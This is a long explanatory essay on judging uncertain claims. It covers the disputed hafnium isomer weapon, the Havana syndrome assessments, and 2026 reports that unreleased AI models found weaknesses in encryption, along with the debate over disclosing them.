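Zimmerman asked JASON, a group of leading scientists who advise the US government, separate questions about the physics and the weapon. According to Zimmerman, JASON concluded that the proposed mechanism did not agree with known principles and that Collins had not demonstrated faster decay. It also concluded that no one could produce useful quantities of the isomer within 20 years, or make large numbers of nuclei release their energy almost simultaneously.

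The 1999 review, led by the Caltech theorist Steven Koonin, called the result "a priori implausible" and the experiment "inconclusive, at best". It recommended a decisive test at a synchrotron, a large machine that produces intense X-rays.

### Two null results at Argonne

Physicists from three national laboratories carried out that test at Argonne National Laboratory in Illinois, using a beam more than 10,000 times as intense as the dental machine's (Ahmad, Banar and colleagues, 2001, *Search for X-Ray Induced Acceleration*). As it decays, the hafnium nucleus normally passes through a state with a half-life of about four seconds, so any extra gamma rays should have continued briefly after the X-rays stopped. The team irradiated the hafnium for 11 seconds, blocked the beam for 22, and compared the gamma rays from the first and second halves of those 22 seconds.

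If the Dallas result had been correct, the stronger beam should have made the isomer decay about 20,000 times faster than normal. The rate stayed constant to within 2 percent, so any effect was about a million times smaller than expected. The team also found no nuclei that skipped the four-second state and released their energy during the irradiation, although this check was about ten times less sensitive.

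Collins replied that X-rays below 20 kiloelectronvolts (keV) caused the effect, and that aluminium in the Argonne samples had blocked them. The objection was fair in principle, but the paper had already reported a limit at 8 keV. That limit was 25 times weaker than the main one but still hundreds of times below the lowest value the Dallas group had reported.

The Argonne team repeated the experiment in 2002 with thin layers of hafnium that let the weaker X-rays through, and again found no effect. Its final analysis, *Search for X-ray induced decay of the 31-yr isomer of 178Hf* (2004), excluded an effect of the claimed size for X-rays from 7 to 100 keV. Collins called the result the team's "second published failure" and said the new samples contained too little of the isomer.

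Collins's best evidence by then came from a synchrotron in Japan. *Tunable synchrotron radiation used to induce γ-emission from the 31 year isomer* (2002) reported an excess of four standard deviations at an X-ray energy just above 9.5 keV. This was stronger than the original result, and it fitted the new explanation because hafnium's electrons begin to absorb more X-rays at that energy. But the Argonne beam had included that energy, so a real effect should have appeared there too. Sceptics also complained that Collins had not explained how he chose the baseline for measuring the excess.

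James Carroll, a co-author of Collins's original claim, later ran several hafnium experiments with other colleagues and found no effect in any of them. Because he had co-authored the claim, his results are hard to attribute to hostility. Fourmilab's *Reading List* (2006), a review of a book about the affair, adds that Collins refused to repeat the experiment with ordinary hafnium, a test that would have shown whether the tiny excess disappeared without the isomer.

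*The (178m2)Hf Controversy*, a Livermore report, said that an outsider had difficulty telling whether the effect was real, because both sides stood by their observations. The sensitivity of each experiment was a better guide than the number of papers on each side, because Argonne would have seen an enormous signal if the original claim had been true.

### What the null results left open

The Argonne results ruled out X-rays in the tested range triggering the isomer at the claimed rate, but did not show that X-rays never trigger it. Ahmad and colleagues estimated that an effect of the strength known from other nuclei might be about 20 times smaller than their limit, too small for their experiment to detect.

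The results also did not cover other isomers or other triggers. Physicists had already shown that high-energy photons can trigger an isomer of tantalum, though each photon carries about 37 times the energy that the nucleus releases. In 2018 another group reported releasing an isomer's energy when a nucleus captured an electron. The Chinese Academy of Sciences' *Physicists Reinvestigate Nuclear Excitation by Electron Capture Using Isomer Beam* (2022) reports that a Chinese team looked for that effect and did not find it, casting doubt on the 2018 report. *Isomer depletion via nuclear excitation by inelastic electron scattering* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) has since calculated how passing electrons might release an isomer's energy. Researchers still publish openly on the general question.

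Several arguments against a hafnium bomb hold even if Collins was right about the trigger. William Herrmannsfeldt, a Stanford physicist on the Pentagon's hafnium panel, used Collins's own figures to calculate that it would take about 16 units of X-ray energy to release 2.45 units from the hafnium. An explosion would need a chain reaction to make up the difference, and Herrmannsfeldt calculated that this was impossible because too much of the energy would be lost. JASON argued that the bomb was "guaranteed to fizzle" because the material would fly apart too early even if a chain reaction started.

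Simple arithmetic contradicted some of the claims. Zimmerman heard that the Pentagon expected a five-pound hafnium grenade to explode with the force of two kilotons of TNT. By Livermore's figures, five pounds of the pure isomer would contain energy equal to a little over half a kiloton. The isomer would also have cost about a billion dollars a gram, or more than two trillion dollars for five pounds.

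### Why the funding continued

In 2002 the Institute for Defense Analyses, a research centre that works for the Pentagon, concluded that the original paper "was flawed and should not have passed peer review". At the end of that year the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), which funds speculative military research, set up a panel to plan large-scale production of the isomer.

The panel invited Collins to its first meeting, in May 2003. Herrmannsfeldt begged the chairman to invite someone from Argonne as well and was told that it would be "too disruptive". In August, Herrmannsfeldt and four other panel members asked for an independent review of the evidence before any more work on production or applications. They had not received one by the following May.

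DARPA accepted that the claim was controversial but argued that it had to guard against "technological surprise", the possibility that an adversary would develop the weapon first. A 2002 Pentagon list of critical technologies used history to make the same argument, stating that less than six years separated the first paper describing nuclear fission from the first use of a nuclear weapon. The interval was actually six years and seven months. More importantly, unlike the controversial claim, fission was confirmed by laboratories in several countries within weeks.

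The journalist Sharon Weinberger, whose reporting brought the program to public attention, did not think the initial investigation was foolish. In *Scary Things That Don’t Exist* (2008), she wrote that the Pentagon sometimes cannot wait for scientists to agree. She objected that DARPA paid only researchers who had taken part in the original work and never funded an independent attempt to repeat it. A small chance of a revolutionary weapon can justify paying for a good test, but not planning production while ignoring others' good tests.

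Intelligence about Russia also encouraged the program. Before Zimmerman started his new job, the Defense Intelligence Agency told him that Russia had shown interest in isomers and had a large, expensive "enigma site" whose purpose American analysts did not know. The briefers concluded that the site was probably for isomer research. But Russia could have built a large secret facility for many reasons, so the site was weak evidence of an isomer program. The Argonne results were better evidence about the threat than more photographs of the site would have been, because the same physics applies in Russia.

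Herrmannsfeldt worried that publicity for the Pentagon's plans might encourage other countries to pursue isomer weapons. Their interest would then have seemed to confirm the original fear.

### How the program ended

DARPA planned to spend $30 million on hafnium in fiscal years 2004 and 2005, but cut that by about half in the spring of 2004. The Washington Post Magazine had published Weinberger's article about the program that March. AIP's *Armed Services Committees Refuse to Authorize SIER Weapon Research* records that the administration requested $4.0 million for the program in 2005 and that both committees recommended removing it. The House committee told the Pentagon to end the program, and was especially sceptical of research on production before anyone had shown that triggering was possible. The Senate committee preferred a smaller program of basic research. These figures are planned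 and requested amounts, not what DARPA finally spent.

Zimmerman says the law barred the Pentagon within months from spending money on isomers. The Department of Energy then supported one more triggering experiment, at Brookhaven National Laboratory. Zimmerman suggested that the researchers also test ordinary hafnium, without knowing which sample they were measuring, but they rejected the idea. An official later told members of the old panel that the experiment had been highly successful. The researchers had published no results when Zimmerman wrote his account, and an announcement of success without data is very weak evidence. By 2008, according to Weinberger, active work on a hafnium bomb appeared to have stopped.

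### Earlier fears of Soviet beams

The Pentagon had worried about exotic Soviet weapons before. In 1977 George Keegan, a retired head of US Air Force intelligence, warned that the Soviet Union was developing a beam that could destroy American nuclear warheads in flight. His evidence centred on another mysterious facility, in Kazakhstan. Weinberger reports that the site turned out to have nothing to do with lasers and that there had been no breakthrough. Keegan was wrong about what the Soviet Union had in 1977, but that did not make all such weapons impossible. The US Navy deployed a laser weapon in 2014, though it was designed to disable drones and small boats.

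During the 1960s American officials discovered that someone was beaming low-level microwaves at the US embassy in Moscow, and some feared an attempt at mind control. From 1965 the Pentagon studied the effects of microwaves on behaviour in a secret program called Project Pandora, which included experiments on monkeys and on sailors who did not know they were being exposed. The program ended in 1970 with mixed results, and officials eventually attributed the signal to eavesdropping. An analyst who asked only whether the Soviets were using a microwave device would have correctly answered yes, even though the fears about what the device could do were mistaken.

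Weinberger chose these examples to warn against exaggerated threats, so they cannot supply a base rate.

### What the Havana syndrome assessments covered

In late 2016, American diplomats and intelligence officers in Cuba began reporting unexplained neurological symptoms. Some heard a sudden high-pitched noise or felt intense pressure in the head, followed by headaches, dizziness or trouble remembering. More than 1,400 people connected with the US government have since reported such incidents around the world, according to *What the House report says about Havana Syndrome* (Silverman, 2026).

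In February 2022 the intelligence agencies released the conclusions of an expert panel that had studied possible causes but not who might be responsible. The panel found that pulsed electromagnetic energy, particularly at radio frequencies, "plausibly explains" the main features of the most puzzling cases. It also noted gaps in the evidence, including a lack of research on how such signals affect people. Calling the explanation plausible does not establish how likely it is or show that anyone had built a device.

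In the intelligence agencies' joint assessment of March 2023, most agencies judged it "very unlikely" that a foreign adversary had caused the incidents, although their confidence varied. They also saw no credible evidence that an adversary had a weapon that was causing them. Under the agencies' own standard, "very unlikely" means a probability of 5 to 20 percent.

Seven agencies or parts of agencies took part in the January 2025 update. Five kept to "very unlikely". The other two moved to "a roughly even chance", which means 45 to 55 percent, but about different claims. One saw a roughly even chance that a foreign actor had used a new weapon or prototype to harm a small number of the people who reported symptoms. The other saw a roughly even chance that a foreign actor had developed such a device, but thought it unlikely to have caused any of the reported incidents. Both had low confidence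 in their judgments, meaning they considered the evidence thin or unreliable.

| Body and date | Wording | Claim covered |
|---|---|---|
| Expert panel, February 2022 | Pulsed electromagnetic energy "plausibly explains" the main features of some cases | Possible |
| Most agencies, March 2023 | "Very unlikely" that a foreign adversary was responsible | Used |
| Five of seven components, January 2025 | "Very unlikely" that a foreign adversary was responsible | Used |
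| One component, January 2025 | "Roughly even chance" that a foreign actor had developed a device, but unlikely that it caused the incidents | Possessed, and separately used |
| One component, January 2025 | "Roughly even chance" that a foreign actor had used a device on a small number of people | Used |

The panel's and the majority's views were compatible, since a beam could be capable of causing the symptoms even if nobody had aimed one at the people who reported them. In 2025, the majority disagreed instead with the component that thought an attack was about as likely as not. That component must also have thought it at least about as likely as not that a device was possible and that someone had one.

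### The medical evidence

The National Institutes of Health, the US government's medical research agency, published two studies in March 2024. One compared brain scans of 81 people who had reported incidents with those of 48 healthy people and found no significant sign of injury. The other found no difference in most clinical measures. The researchers emphasised that the symptoms were real and could be disabling.

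These studies tested whether the patients as a group had injuries that the scans and examinations could detect. They could not rule out an injury too subtle to appear on a scan, and half of the scans took place more than 80 days after the incident. Comparing averages is also a poor way to find a few unusual patients. For example, if a weapon had injured five of the 81 patients and the rest had ordinary illnesses, the group's average might hardly differ from that of healthy people.

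Other doctors had reached different conclusions. Michael Hoffer, a specialist at the University of Miami, examined patients in 2017 and identified injuries like those caused by bomb blasts, although the patients had not suffered a blow to the head. Such findings support the claim that something harmed those patients, but they do not identify the cause. Doctors may also mistake common variations for damage if they do not examine healthy people in the same way.

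### The withdrawn assessments and the House investigation

In June 2026 the outgoing director of national intelligence, Tulsi Gabbard, withdrew the 2023 and 2025 assessments. Her office told Congress that they had selectively left out evidence, misdescribed sources and relied on an "ethically flawed medical study" (Nava, 2026, *Outgoing DNI Tulsi Gabbard rescinds ‘ethically flawed’ Biden-era Havana Syndrome findings*). NIH had ended its research in August 2024 after an internal inquiry found that some participants had been pressured to join, though not by NIH.

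The House Intelligence Committee (2026) released an unclassified report that December, after a four-year investigation under its Republican majority. The committee accuses CIA officials and some NIH researchers of "highly questionable behaviors" and of trying to cover them up. It also alleges that CIA analysts misrepresented how reliable the medical evidence was and did not disclose their agency's involvement in producing it. The committee's chairman, Rick Crawford, called the NIH results "completely manufactured". These are allegations. The director of NIH has opened an inquiry into the research.

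If the allegations are true, the CIA influenced the medical studies and then cited them in the intelligence assessments, so the two were not independent evidence against an attack and both deserve less weight. But this would not be evidence that an attack occurred. The House report does not determine what caused the incidents or whether a foreign government was responsible, and Gabbard's withdrawal left the government without a current joint estimate of the probability that one was.

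### Arguments for and against an attack

The best argument for an attack relies on only a few of the 1,400 reports. In these early cases, people suddenly heard a sound or felt pressure, often with a strong sense that it came from one direction. The 2022 panel thought these features were unusual enough to distinguish the cases from ordinary illness. Michael Rey and Oriana Zill de Granados, television producers who published a book on the subject in October 2026, argue that directed-energy weapons, which fire beams of energy, may have caused some incidents. Suarez (2026), in *Ten Years After Havana*, cites their evidence that members of a Russian military intelligence unit had travelled to places where incidents occurred.

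The travel records would be strong evidence if the unit's members were rarely in those cities at other times. But intelligence officers travel a lot, often to places with large American embassies. Someone would also have to count the trips with no reported incident and the incidents with no matching trip.

Sceptics point out that the symptoms are common and have many causes. The withdrawn assessments suggested existing medical conditions, ordinary illnesses and environmental factors as explanations. Once the government had asked its staff to report unusual symptoms, it was bound to receive many such reports, whether or not a weapon existed. American agencies had also spent years looking for a foreign attacker, and most of them still thought one very unlikely. That is meaningful evidence against a large worldwide campaign, which would have involved many people and left many traces. It is weaker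 evidence against a few attacks by a small, careful unit, and weaker still if analysts left out reports that did not fit.

A large campaign of attacks therefore seems very improbable on the public evidence, but a few attacks remain possible. That evidence is too poor to support a precise probability for a few attacks. In 2025, two groups of analysts with access to secret information looked at much the same evidence and gave estimates as different as "very unlikely" and "roughly even".

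### Why experiments settled only the hafnium dispute

Collins named a material, a trigger and the size of the effect, so other physicists could calculate what they should see with a stronger beam. A result of zero was then very hard to reconcile with the claim. His revised claim also specified an X-ray energy that the next experiment could cover. Nobody has described a Havana device in comparable detail, so investigators do not know what signal to expect. If a laboratory tested one kind of beam and found it harmless, proponents could reasonably suggest another.

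The hafnium was also still available for anyone to repeat the measurement, and both sides published their data or at least their main results. Investigators cannot rerun what happened in Havana in 2016, and they cannot ethically expose people to a suspected weapon to see whether it causes lasting harm. Much of the remaining evidence is secret. The House committee's longer report is classified, so outsiders can read the committee's accusations against the agencies but cannot check most of the evidence for them.

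An experiment could still answer part of the Havana question. CNN reported in January 2026 that the Pentagon had spent more than a year testing a device bought in an undercover operation. Some investigators reportedly suspected the device of causing the symptoms, while others in the government doubted any connection. If tests showed that it could produce those symptoms, they would establish that such a weapon is possible and that someone had possessed one, but not that anyone had used it in Havana.

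Evidence that such a device was used would have to place it, or its operators, near the victims when they fell ill. The government may now be looking for this evidence. *Company That Bragged It Could Track U.S. Spies* (Biddle, 2026) reports that a company specialising in tracking mobile phones has joined an official task force on the incidents. Location records could show whether the same phones were repeatedly nearby when people fell ill, but investigators would also need to check how often those phones were nearby when nobody did.

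## The encryption weaknesses that unreleased AI models found in 2026

In December 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI announced that their unreleased AI models had found weaknesses in encryption. Outsiders had spent about a week before the announcement trying to work out whether rumours of such a finding were true. They had some precedent to guide them, because governments have hidden mathematical discoveries that academics later made themselves.

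Most secure connections on the internet rely on public-key encryption, in which anyone can lock a message with a published key but only the holder of the matching private key can unlock it. The best-known version, RSA, makes the published key by multiplying two very large prime numbers. An eavesdropper who could recover the primes could read the messages. In RSA-2048, a common size, the product has 2,048 binary digits, or about 617 decimal digits. Nobody has publicly factored an RSA key that large, but a big enough quantum computer could do it with a method the mathematician Peter Shor published in 1994. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) therefore began issuing post-quantum standards in 2024. These standards run on ordinary computers and depend on mathematical problems that nobody knew how to solve quickly with a quantum computer. Two of the first three use lattices,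 which are regular grids of points in hundreds of dimensions.

### How far ahead secret codebreakers have been

James Ellis, a researcher at the British agency GCHQ, showed in an internal paper of January 1970 that public-key encryption was possible in principle. His colleague Clifford Cocks found a practical version in November 1973, and two months later Malcolm Williamson worked out how two people could agree on a secret key over an open line. The American academics Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman published the general idea and a way of agreeing on keys in November 1976. In April 1977, Ron Rivest, Adi Shamir and Leonard Adleman described RSA, which is nearly identical to Cocks's version. GCHQ acknowledged its own work only in December 1997.

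IBM and the National Security Agency (NSA) had a longer lead over public researchers in differential cryptanalysis. In this method, the attacker encrypts pairs of messages that differ in a chosen way and uses the differences in the results to work out the key. The IBM team that designed the Data Encryption Standard (DES), the American government's standard cipher, knew of the method by 1974, as did the NSA, which breaks foreign codes and protects the US government's own. Eli Biham and Adi Shamir published the method in 1990. Don Coppersmith, a member of the IBM team, explained in 1994 that the company had kept quiet after discussions with the NSA, because publishing its design reasons would have revealed a technique that worked against many ciphers.

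| Discovery | Known in secret | Public | Lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| The idea of public-key encryption | GCHQ, January 1970 | November 1976 | Almost 7 years |
| RSA, in nearly identical form | GCHQ, November 1973 | April 1977 | About 3½ years |
| Agreeing on a key over an open line | GCHQ, January 1974 | November 1976 | Almost 3 years |
| Differential cryptanalysis | IBM and the NSA, by 1974 | 1990 | About 16 years |
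| A flaw in the first Secure Hash Algorithm | NSA, by 1995 | 1998 | About 3 years |

The last row is the closest precedent for December 2026. A hash function turns a file of any length into a short fingerprint. In 1993 the US government published one designed by the NSA. Two years later the NSA replaced it with a slightly altered version, saying that the change corrected a flaw but not describing the flaw. In 1998 the French researchers Florent Chabaud and Antoine Joux published an attack on the original that did not work on the replacement. Anyone who had followed the NSA's advice in 1995 was therefore protected from the attack without having to know what the flaw was.

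With DES, outsiders noticed the secrecy and drew the wrong conclusion from it. Critics in the 1970s suspected that unexplained tables inside the cipher concealed a back door for the NSA. The designers had in fact chosen those tables to resist an attack that the critics had never heard of. (The critics' other complaint, that the key was too short, was justified.)

These five leads run from about three years to sixteen, but they are not a fair sample. Three of them come from one line of work at one agency. The longest leads may be missing, because the table cannot include any that an agency still holds. It also leaves out discoveries that academics made first. One of these was probably linear cryptanalysis, another general attack, which Mitsuru Matsui published in 1993. DES resists it much less well than it resists differential cryptanalysis, which suggests that the designers of DES did not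 know about it. Most of the five leads also date from a time when few people outside governments studied codes. The record supports the claim that a secret lead of several years is possible in cryptography, but it is a poor guide to how long one would last now, when several companies run models that can do research mathematics.

### July: two attacks in the open

On 28 July Anthropic published two new attacks on cryptographic designs. The next day, the Johns Hopkins cryptographer Matthew Green explained in *Some thoughts about Anthropic's new cryptanalysis results* (2026) that both came from Claude Mythos, which was still unreleased. One broke into HAWK, a proposed post-quantum method for digital signatures, which prove who sent a message. The other improved on known attacks against a shortened version of AES, the cipher that protects most stored and transmitted data. AES scrambles its input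 in 10, 12 or 14 rounds, depending on the key length, and cryptographers attack versions with fewer rounds to gauge the full cipher's safety margin.

Neither result endangered anyone's data, but they showed that a model unavailable to the public was finding new attacks on designs that specialists had already examined. In August, an outsider could reasonably expect Anthropic to try the same model on systems in everyday use, if only to test the model, and to be slower to publish any weakness it found in them. There was no public sign yet that it had found one.

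### The rumours of late November

By the last week of November, a mathematical surprise had become much more plausible. On the 23rd, Anthropic released a proof that VP and VNP are different, a central conjecture about the limits of efficient calculation, and OpenAI released its own later that day. Scott Aaronson, a University of Texas computer scientist who used to work for OpenAI, described both proofs on his blog (Aaronson 2026, *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen*) and noted that Anthropic had also recently proved the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis.

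Readers then asked Aaronson whether the companies had also found something in cryptography, and he would not deny it. According to EconoTimes' *Aaronson Rejects Rumors of Practical RSA-Breaking Factoring Method* (2026), he said OpenAI and Anthropic might hold undisclosed results that could affect current security standards. He rejected the more alarming rumour that one of them had a fast, practical method for factoring large numbers, which would have broken RSA.

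On 28 November the cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase said it had seen no specific information pointing to an immediate practical threat, and that no public information confirmed the factoring rumour. Coinbase had a strong reason to investigate thoroughly, since cryptography protects its customers' money, but an equally strong reason to keep them calm. The Guardian reported the rumours the same day and noted that no company had confirmed them.

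Cryptographers then set up the Cryptography Incident Review Group to assess new attacks and advise on how to disclose them. It listed 21 members from universities, research institutes and industry. Steve Weis, who announced the group, worked at Anthropic, and people online took this as a hint about the rumored encryption discoveries. *Cryptographers form review group in the midst of rumors over encryption discoveries* (Otto, 2026) quotes Weis denying that the post was "any sort of announcement or intentional vague post" and explaining that the group was independent of the company. However, the group's website listed one statement as forthcoming.

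An outsider that weekend had good reason to think at least one company was holding an unpublished result in cryptography. Aaronson is an expert with many contacts in the field, and he had little to gain by inventing the story. A new review group also had a statement on the way, which was more likely if there was something to review. The evidence that anyone could break encryption in everyday use was much weaker. It consisted of anonymous rumours, and Aaronson had rejected the most specific one.

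### How one report came to look like several

News sites soon made Aaronson's remarks sound firmer. EconoTimes wrote that the companies "may hold" undisclosed results. A day later, Wisevoter's *Scott Aaronson Says AI Labs Hold Crypto Breakthroughs* (2026) used "likely" in its summary and no qualifier in its headline. A reader could easily have mistaken the two articles for independent reports of a hidden breakthrough, though both described Aaronson's remarks.

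The headline lost a distinction that Aaronson made in *Now It Can Be Told* (2026). He compared the situation to hearing meowing from a bag. He was almost certain the bag held a cat, meaning some real result, but he had also heard that it held venomous snakes and live Ebola, and did not know how much of that to believe. The headline was fair about the existence of a result, on which Aaronson was if anything more confident than "likely". But "breakthroughs", with no further detail, made it easy for readers to be just as confident about the more alarming rumours. Aaronson wrote that he had no specific information about imminent dangers to current encryption, only many rumours "whose chain of custody I can't trace".

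Counting reports from one source as independent can greatly inflate a probability estimate. Suppose, with invented numbers, that someone gives a 5 percent chance that a company can break encryption in everyday use, and that each report of it is three times as likely if the claim is true as if it is false. One report raises the probability to about 14 percent, and four independent reports would raise it to 81 percent. If all four go back to one conversation, the probability should still be about 14 percent. Analysts made a similar mistake with Curveball when they counted his reports again after other sources seemed to agree with him.

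In November there was reason to suspect that separate hints had a common origin, because Anthropic had privately briefed many cryptographers about one forthcoming paper. Each could truthfully hint that something big was coming, and people who heard several of these hints could not tell that they were about the same paper.

One of those briefed, the cryptocurrency entrepreneur Charles Hoskinson, posted a hash of the paper's title so that he could later prove he had known it. Although a good hash function can't be run backwards, anyone can test a guessed title by computing its hash and comparing the two. Michael DeBono used two AI models to generate plausible titles until one matched. The exact title was far better evidence than the general rumour, because anyone could check the match.

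### 30 November: the lattice paper

Later that day Anthropic announced that unreleased Claude models had found a new theoretical way for a quantum computer to attack the lattice problems behind two of the post-quantum standards. The attack is quasi-polynomial, which means its running time grows only a little faster than a fixed power of the problem's size. A secure system needs that time to grow far faster. Aaronson concluded that these structured lattice problems could no longer be considered hard for quantum computers, but he saw no imminent danger. The attack needs a large quantum computer that nobody has built, its fixed overhead would make it impractical even on such a machine, and systems that use these lattice methods generally combine them with older encryption.

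When the Cryptography Incident Review Group published its expected statement, it turned out to be about this result. The group noted that the new method would take far more computing power than existing attacks, which are already impractical (Sabin, 2026, *NSA calls for immediate encryption upgrade after private warnings*). Anthropic wrote that the work did "lower our long-term confidence in structured lattices" but had no practical consequences for today's systems.

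The secret behind the rumours was real but fairly modest. Many people concluded that the rumours had been exaggerated, and Axios, the news site for which Sabin writes, said they had "proved overblown". That was reasonable for the factoring rumour but too hasty for everything else the companies might be holding. The lattice paper gave the rumours an innocent explanation, so they were no longer much evidence of a second, more dangerous result. But losing that evidence should only have returned an outsider to the estimate held before the rumours began, say the 5 percent of the earlier example, and not to a lower one. Aaronson kept the two questions separate, and allowed on the same day that the companies might still have something worse.

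### 2 December: the government's warning

Two days later the NSA urged the operators of the government's most sensitive networks to immediately speed up their move to post-quantum cryptography. The new reason it gave was that AI companies had disclosed recent discoveries that affected the security of "some cryptographic systems currently in use". The NSA did not name the companies or the systems.

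The NSA's guidance did not clearly refer to anything beyond the lattice paper. Matishak and Martin (2026), in *Feds*, pointed to two signs that it might. The NSA had written of "companies" in the plural, while only Anthropic had published a lattice attack, and the guidance left the lattice standards unchanged. Urging everyone to move quickly to lattice-based standards would have been an odd response to an attack on lattices. The phrase "currently in use" was also a poor fit for the lattice paper, which Anthropic had said had no consequences for today's systems. By that evening, an outsider could reasonably have concluded that there was probably a separate, undisclosed finding.

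On 3 December, British cybersecurity officials acknowledged a previously undisclosed discovery affecting cryptography in current use, according to a report by The Register quoted in *NSA Post-Quantum Cryptography Advisory* (Tsai, 2026). Eight technology companies (Amazon, Anthropic, Apple, Cloudflare, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Oracle) backed the call to upgrade after private briefings. Matthew Prince, the chief executive of Cloudflare, which carries and protects a large share of the world's web traffic, wrote in a post, "Yes, we were briefed on something. Yes, it's a big deal" (Sabin and Olson, 2026, *Do not ignore this. Do not underestimate it*).

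These endorsements are good evidence that a real finding existed, because companies with their own cryptographers had heard some account of it and publicly backed an expensive recommendation. They don't count as eight or nine separate discoveries, since most of the firms were repeating what they had learned in the briefings, and the British officials may have got their information from Washington. The public still had to rely on the judgment of people who had seen the finding to know how serious it was.

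Several cryptographers tried to deduce the affected systems from guidance in which the NSA told operators to find and remove certain encryption methods. Matishak and Martin point out that the guidance does not describe any of these methods as broken or weakened, and that none of them were approved for these government networks. The NSA would therefore have had reason to ask for their removal even without a discovery, which weakens the list as evidence of which systems were affected.

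Within hours of the warning, four bitcoin wallets that had been inactive for almost 17 years each moved 50 bitcoins to newer, more secure types of address. The owners may have feared the weakness or just been careful with a lot of money, but the transfers aren't evidence about the weakness itself.

### What "no immediate threat" covers

The three official reassurances that week were similar but worded differently. The NSA, the White House cyber office and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency wrote in a joint statement on 2 December that recent advances did not present "an immediate and widespread threat" to the affected cryptography. The British officials spoke of "no immediate threat". Anthropic and OpenAI wrote on 5 December that their findings "aren't an immediate threat to the public".

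The American agencies' wording is the narrowest. It would be true if there were no danger, if the danger were widespread but some years off, or if it were immediate but confined to a few targets. The companies' wording is consistent with an immediate threat to somebody other than the public. This doesn't mean the drafters were hiding a narrow threat, but "encryption is safe for now" would overstate all three statements.

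The companies said in their joint statement that researchers at the two firms had found the weaknesses separately while testing unreleased models. They said the weaknesses lay in the underlying mathematics, were unrelated to the lattice papers and did not affect NIST's post-quantum standards. The companies would not publish their methods or say exactly when they had made the discoveries.

From that day an outsider could be confident that AI models had found real flaws in cryptography that people rely on, because the statement's named authors would be embarrassed if it proved false and two fierce competitors had agreed on it. The discovery also weakens the common argument that a cipher must be sound because experts have studied it in public for years without breaking it.

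On 6 December, *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* (VandeHei, 2026) gave an account that sounds much more worrying. It reported that Anthropic, OpenAI and, to a lesser extent, Google had told the government they were making much faster progress than expected on mathematics that could help to unlock encryption. VandeHei wrote that the companies "have NOT cracked encryption" but believe they "plausibly COULD if they threw enough compute at it".

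This and the official reassurances can both be true, because a threat that depends on a large, deliberate investment of computing power is not immediate while nobody makes that investment. With enough computing power, anyone can break RSA-2048 by trying possible factors, but it would take vastly longer than the age of the universe. The claim is therefore alarming only if "enough" is an amount that a company or government could really assemble, and VandeHei gives no figure. "Plausibly" is also the companies' reported belief about something they have not tried, relayed by a journalist who names no sources. A cautious reader would take the report as a reason to think a practical break within a few years much more likely than it seemed in October, but would not give a precise probability.

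VandeHei also reported that people had been discussing the matter privately since the summer. If so, the government knew of the companies' progress two to six months before the public did. That is near the short end of the AI Futures Project's guess of three to nine months for the usual delay between developing a leading AI ability and announcing it. This is a single case, and the public learned only that the weaknesses existed, not how to exploit them.

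With these accounts in hand, it is possible to go back over what people believed in late November.

| Belief | What later disclosures showed |
|---|---|
| AI companies are holding unpublished results in cryptography | True, and of more than one kind |
| AI has broken the new post-quantum standards | Close. Anthropic had a theoretical attack on the mathematics behind two of them, but it is impractical and needs a quantum computer |
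| A company has a practical, fast method for factoring large numbers | Very probably false. Aaronson rejected it, and it conflicts with the companies' statement that there is no immediate threat |
| Someone can already read ordinary encrypted traffic | No public evidence, and VandeHei reports that the companies cannot |
| The lattice paper explains all the rumours (a common view after 30 November) | There was a separate and more serious finding, whether or not the rumours came from it |

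The people who believed the most dramatic rumours and those who dismissed all of them did about equally badly. Aaronson's post was the best guide available at the time. He was sure that there was a result, doubted that it was dangerous, and said which of his beliefs came from hearsay. Hundreds of people abused him for it online, including one who demanded that his university fire him, and the *Financial Times* called the post "very annoying".

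### Whether to withhold the findings

Users of a broken cipher need years to replace it, while an attacker may need only days to copy a published attack. This is the main argument for secrecy, and it is why researchers who find a software flaw usually tell the maker privately first. A software maker can often release a fix within weeks, but a weakness in a cipher's mathematics can't be fixed, so every bank, phone and server that uses the cipher has to switch to another one.

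Keeping the details secret offers limited protection. Because the companies announced that the weaknesses exist, capable rivals now know there is something to find, just as Soviet physicists knew after Hiroshima that an atomic bomb was possible. Rivals can also narrow their search, since the announcement ruled out the post-quantum standards. The details are also stored on the companies' computers, where they could be stolen. Sabin and Olson observe that any such method immediately becomes a prime target for foreign spies, and VandeHei reports that American intelligence officials fear China could steal the work. Anthropic and OpenAI responded by restricting access to the findings and tightening security around their most capable models.

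How long secrecy helps depends on how soon someone else makes the same discovery. There is some reason to expect that to be soon, because Anthropic and OpenAI found weaknesses independently within months of each other and had earlier released proofs of the VP and VNP conjecture on the same day. This evidence is not conclusive, because the companies have not disclosed whether they found the same weaknesses, and one may have had its proof ready for weeks and released it only when the other did. Both also have more advanced models than most of their competitors, so others may take longer. Still, a sixteen-year lead like the one the NSA and IBM had seems very unlikely now.

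Shafi Goldwasser, a Turing Award-winning cryptographer, argued in the first week of December that slowing legitimate research will not stop adversaries from making similar discoveries. Anthropic and OpenAI cite her in their joint statement. Her argument against limiting research is strong if adversaries have models of comparable ability, but it does not settle what researchers should do with their findings, and the companies that quote her are withholding theirs. If adversaries are close behind, secrecy achieves less, but publication would also expose more users who had not yet switched encryption. For both reasons, how quickly users switch matters more than keeping the findings secret.

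One argument for openness is that cryptographers trust a system after many people have tried to break it in public and failed. That process stops working when the most capable attackers keep their results secret, because users see only the attempts that failed or did no harm. Outsiders also cannot check whether the companies have understood the danger correctly, or tell which of their own systems to replace first. Secrecy also encourages rumours. Aaronson did not understand why Anthropic had not released the lattice paper once people started talking about it, since it threatened nobody. His objection seems right for that paper, because a few days of silence about a harmless result led to a weekend of alarm and then to complacency just before the real warning. The objection does not apply to findings that might help someone attack systems in use.

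Anthropic took a middle course between full secrecy and immediate publication with the lattice result, showing it to outside cryptographers and the government before releasing it. If independent experts examined the December findings in confidence and reported only how serious they were, the public would at least have a judgment from people who do not sell AI models.

The dispute soon widened from whether to publish results to whether to do the research at all. VandeHei reported that the Trump administration had asked the companies to pause this line of work, and that it was unclear whether all of them had. On 7 December Reuters, citing two unnamed people, reported that the NSA was considering sweeping restrictions on AI-powered cryptography research (Geo News, *US NSA weighing restrictions on AI-powered cryptography work*, 2026). *NSA AI cryptography curbs* (Constantin, 2026) says these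 could include requiring security clearances for researchers and letting the government see their findings first. It adds that, according to Reuters, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic had all paused. The next day the NSA disputed the reports that it had asked for a pause (Barrett, *NSA says it isn't slowing AI*, 2026).

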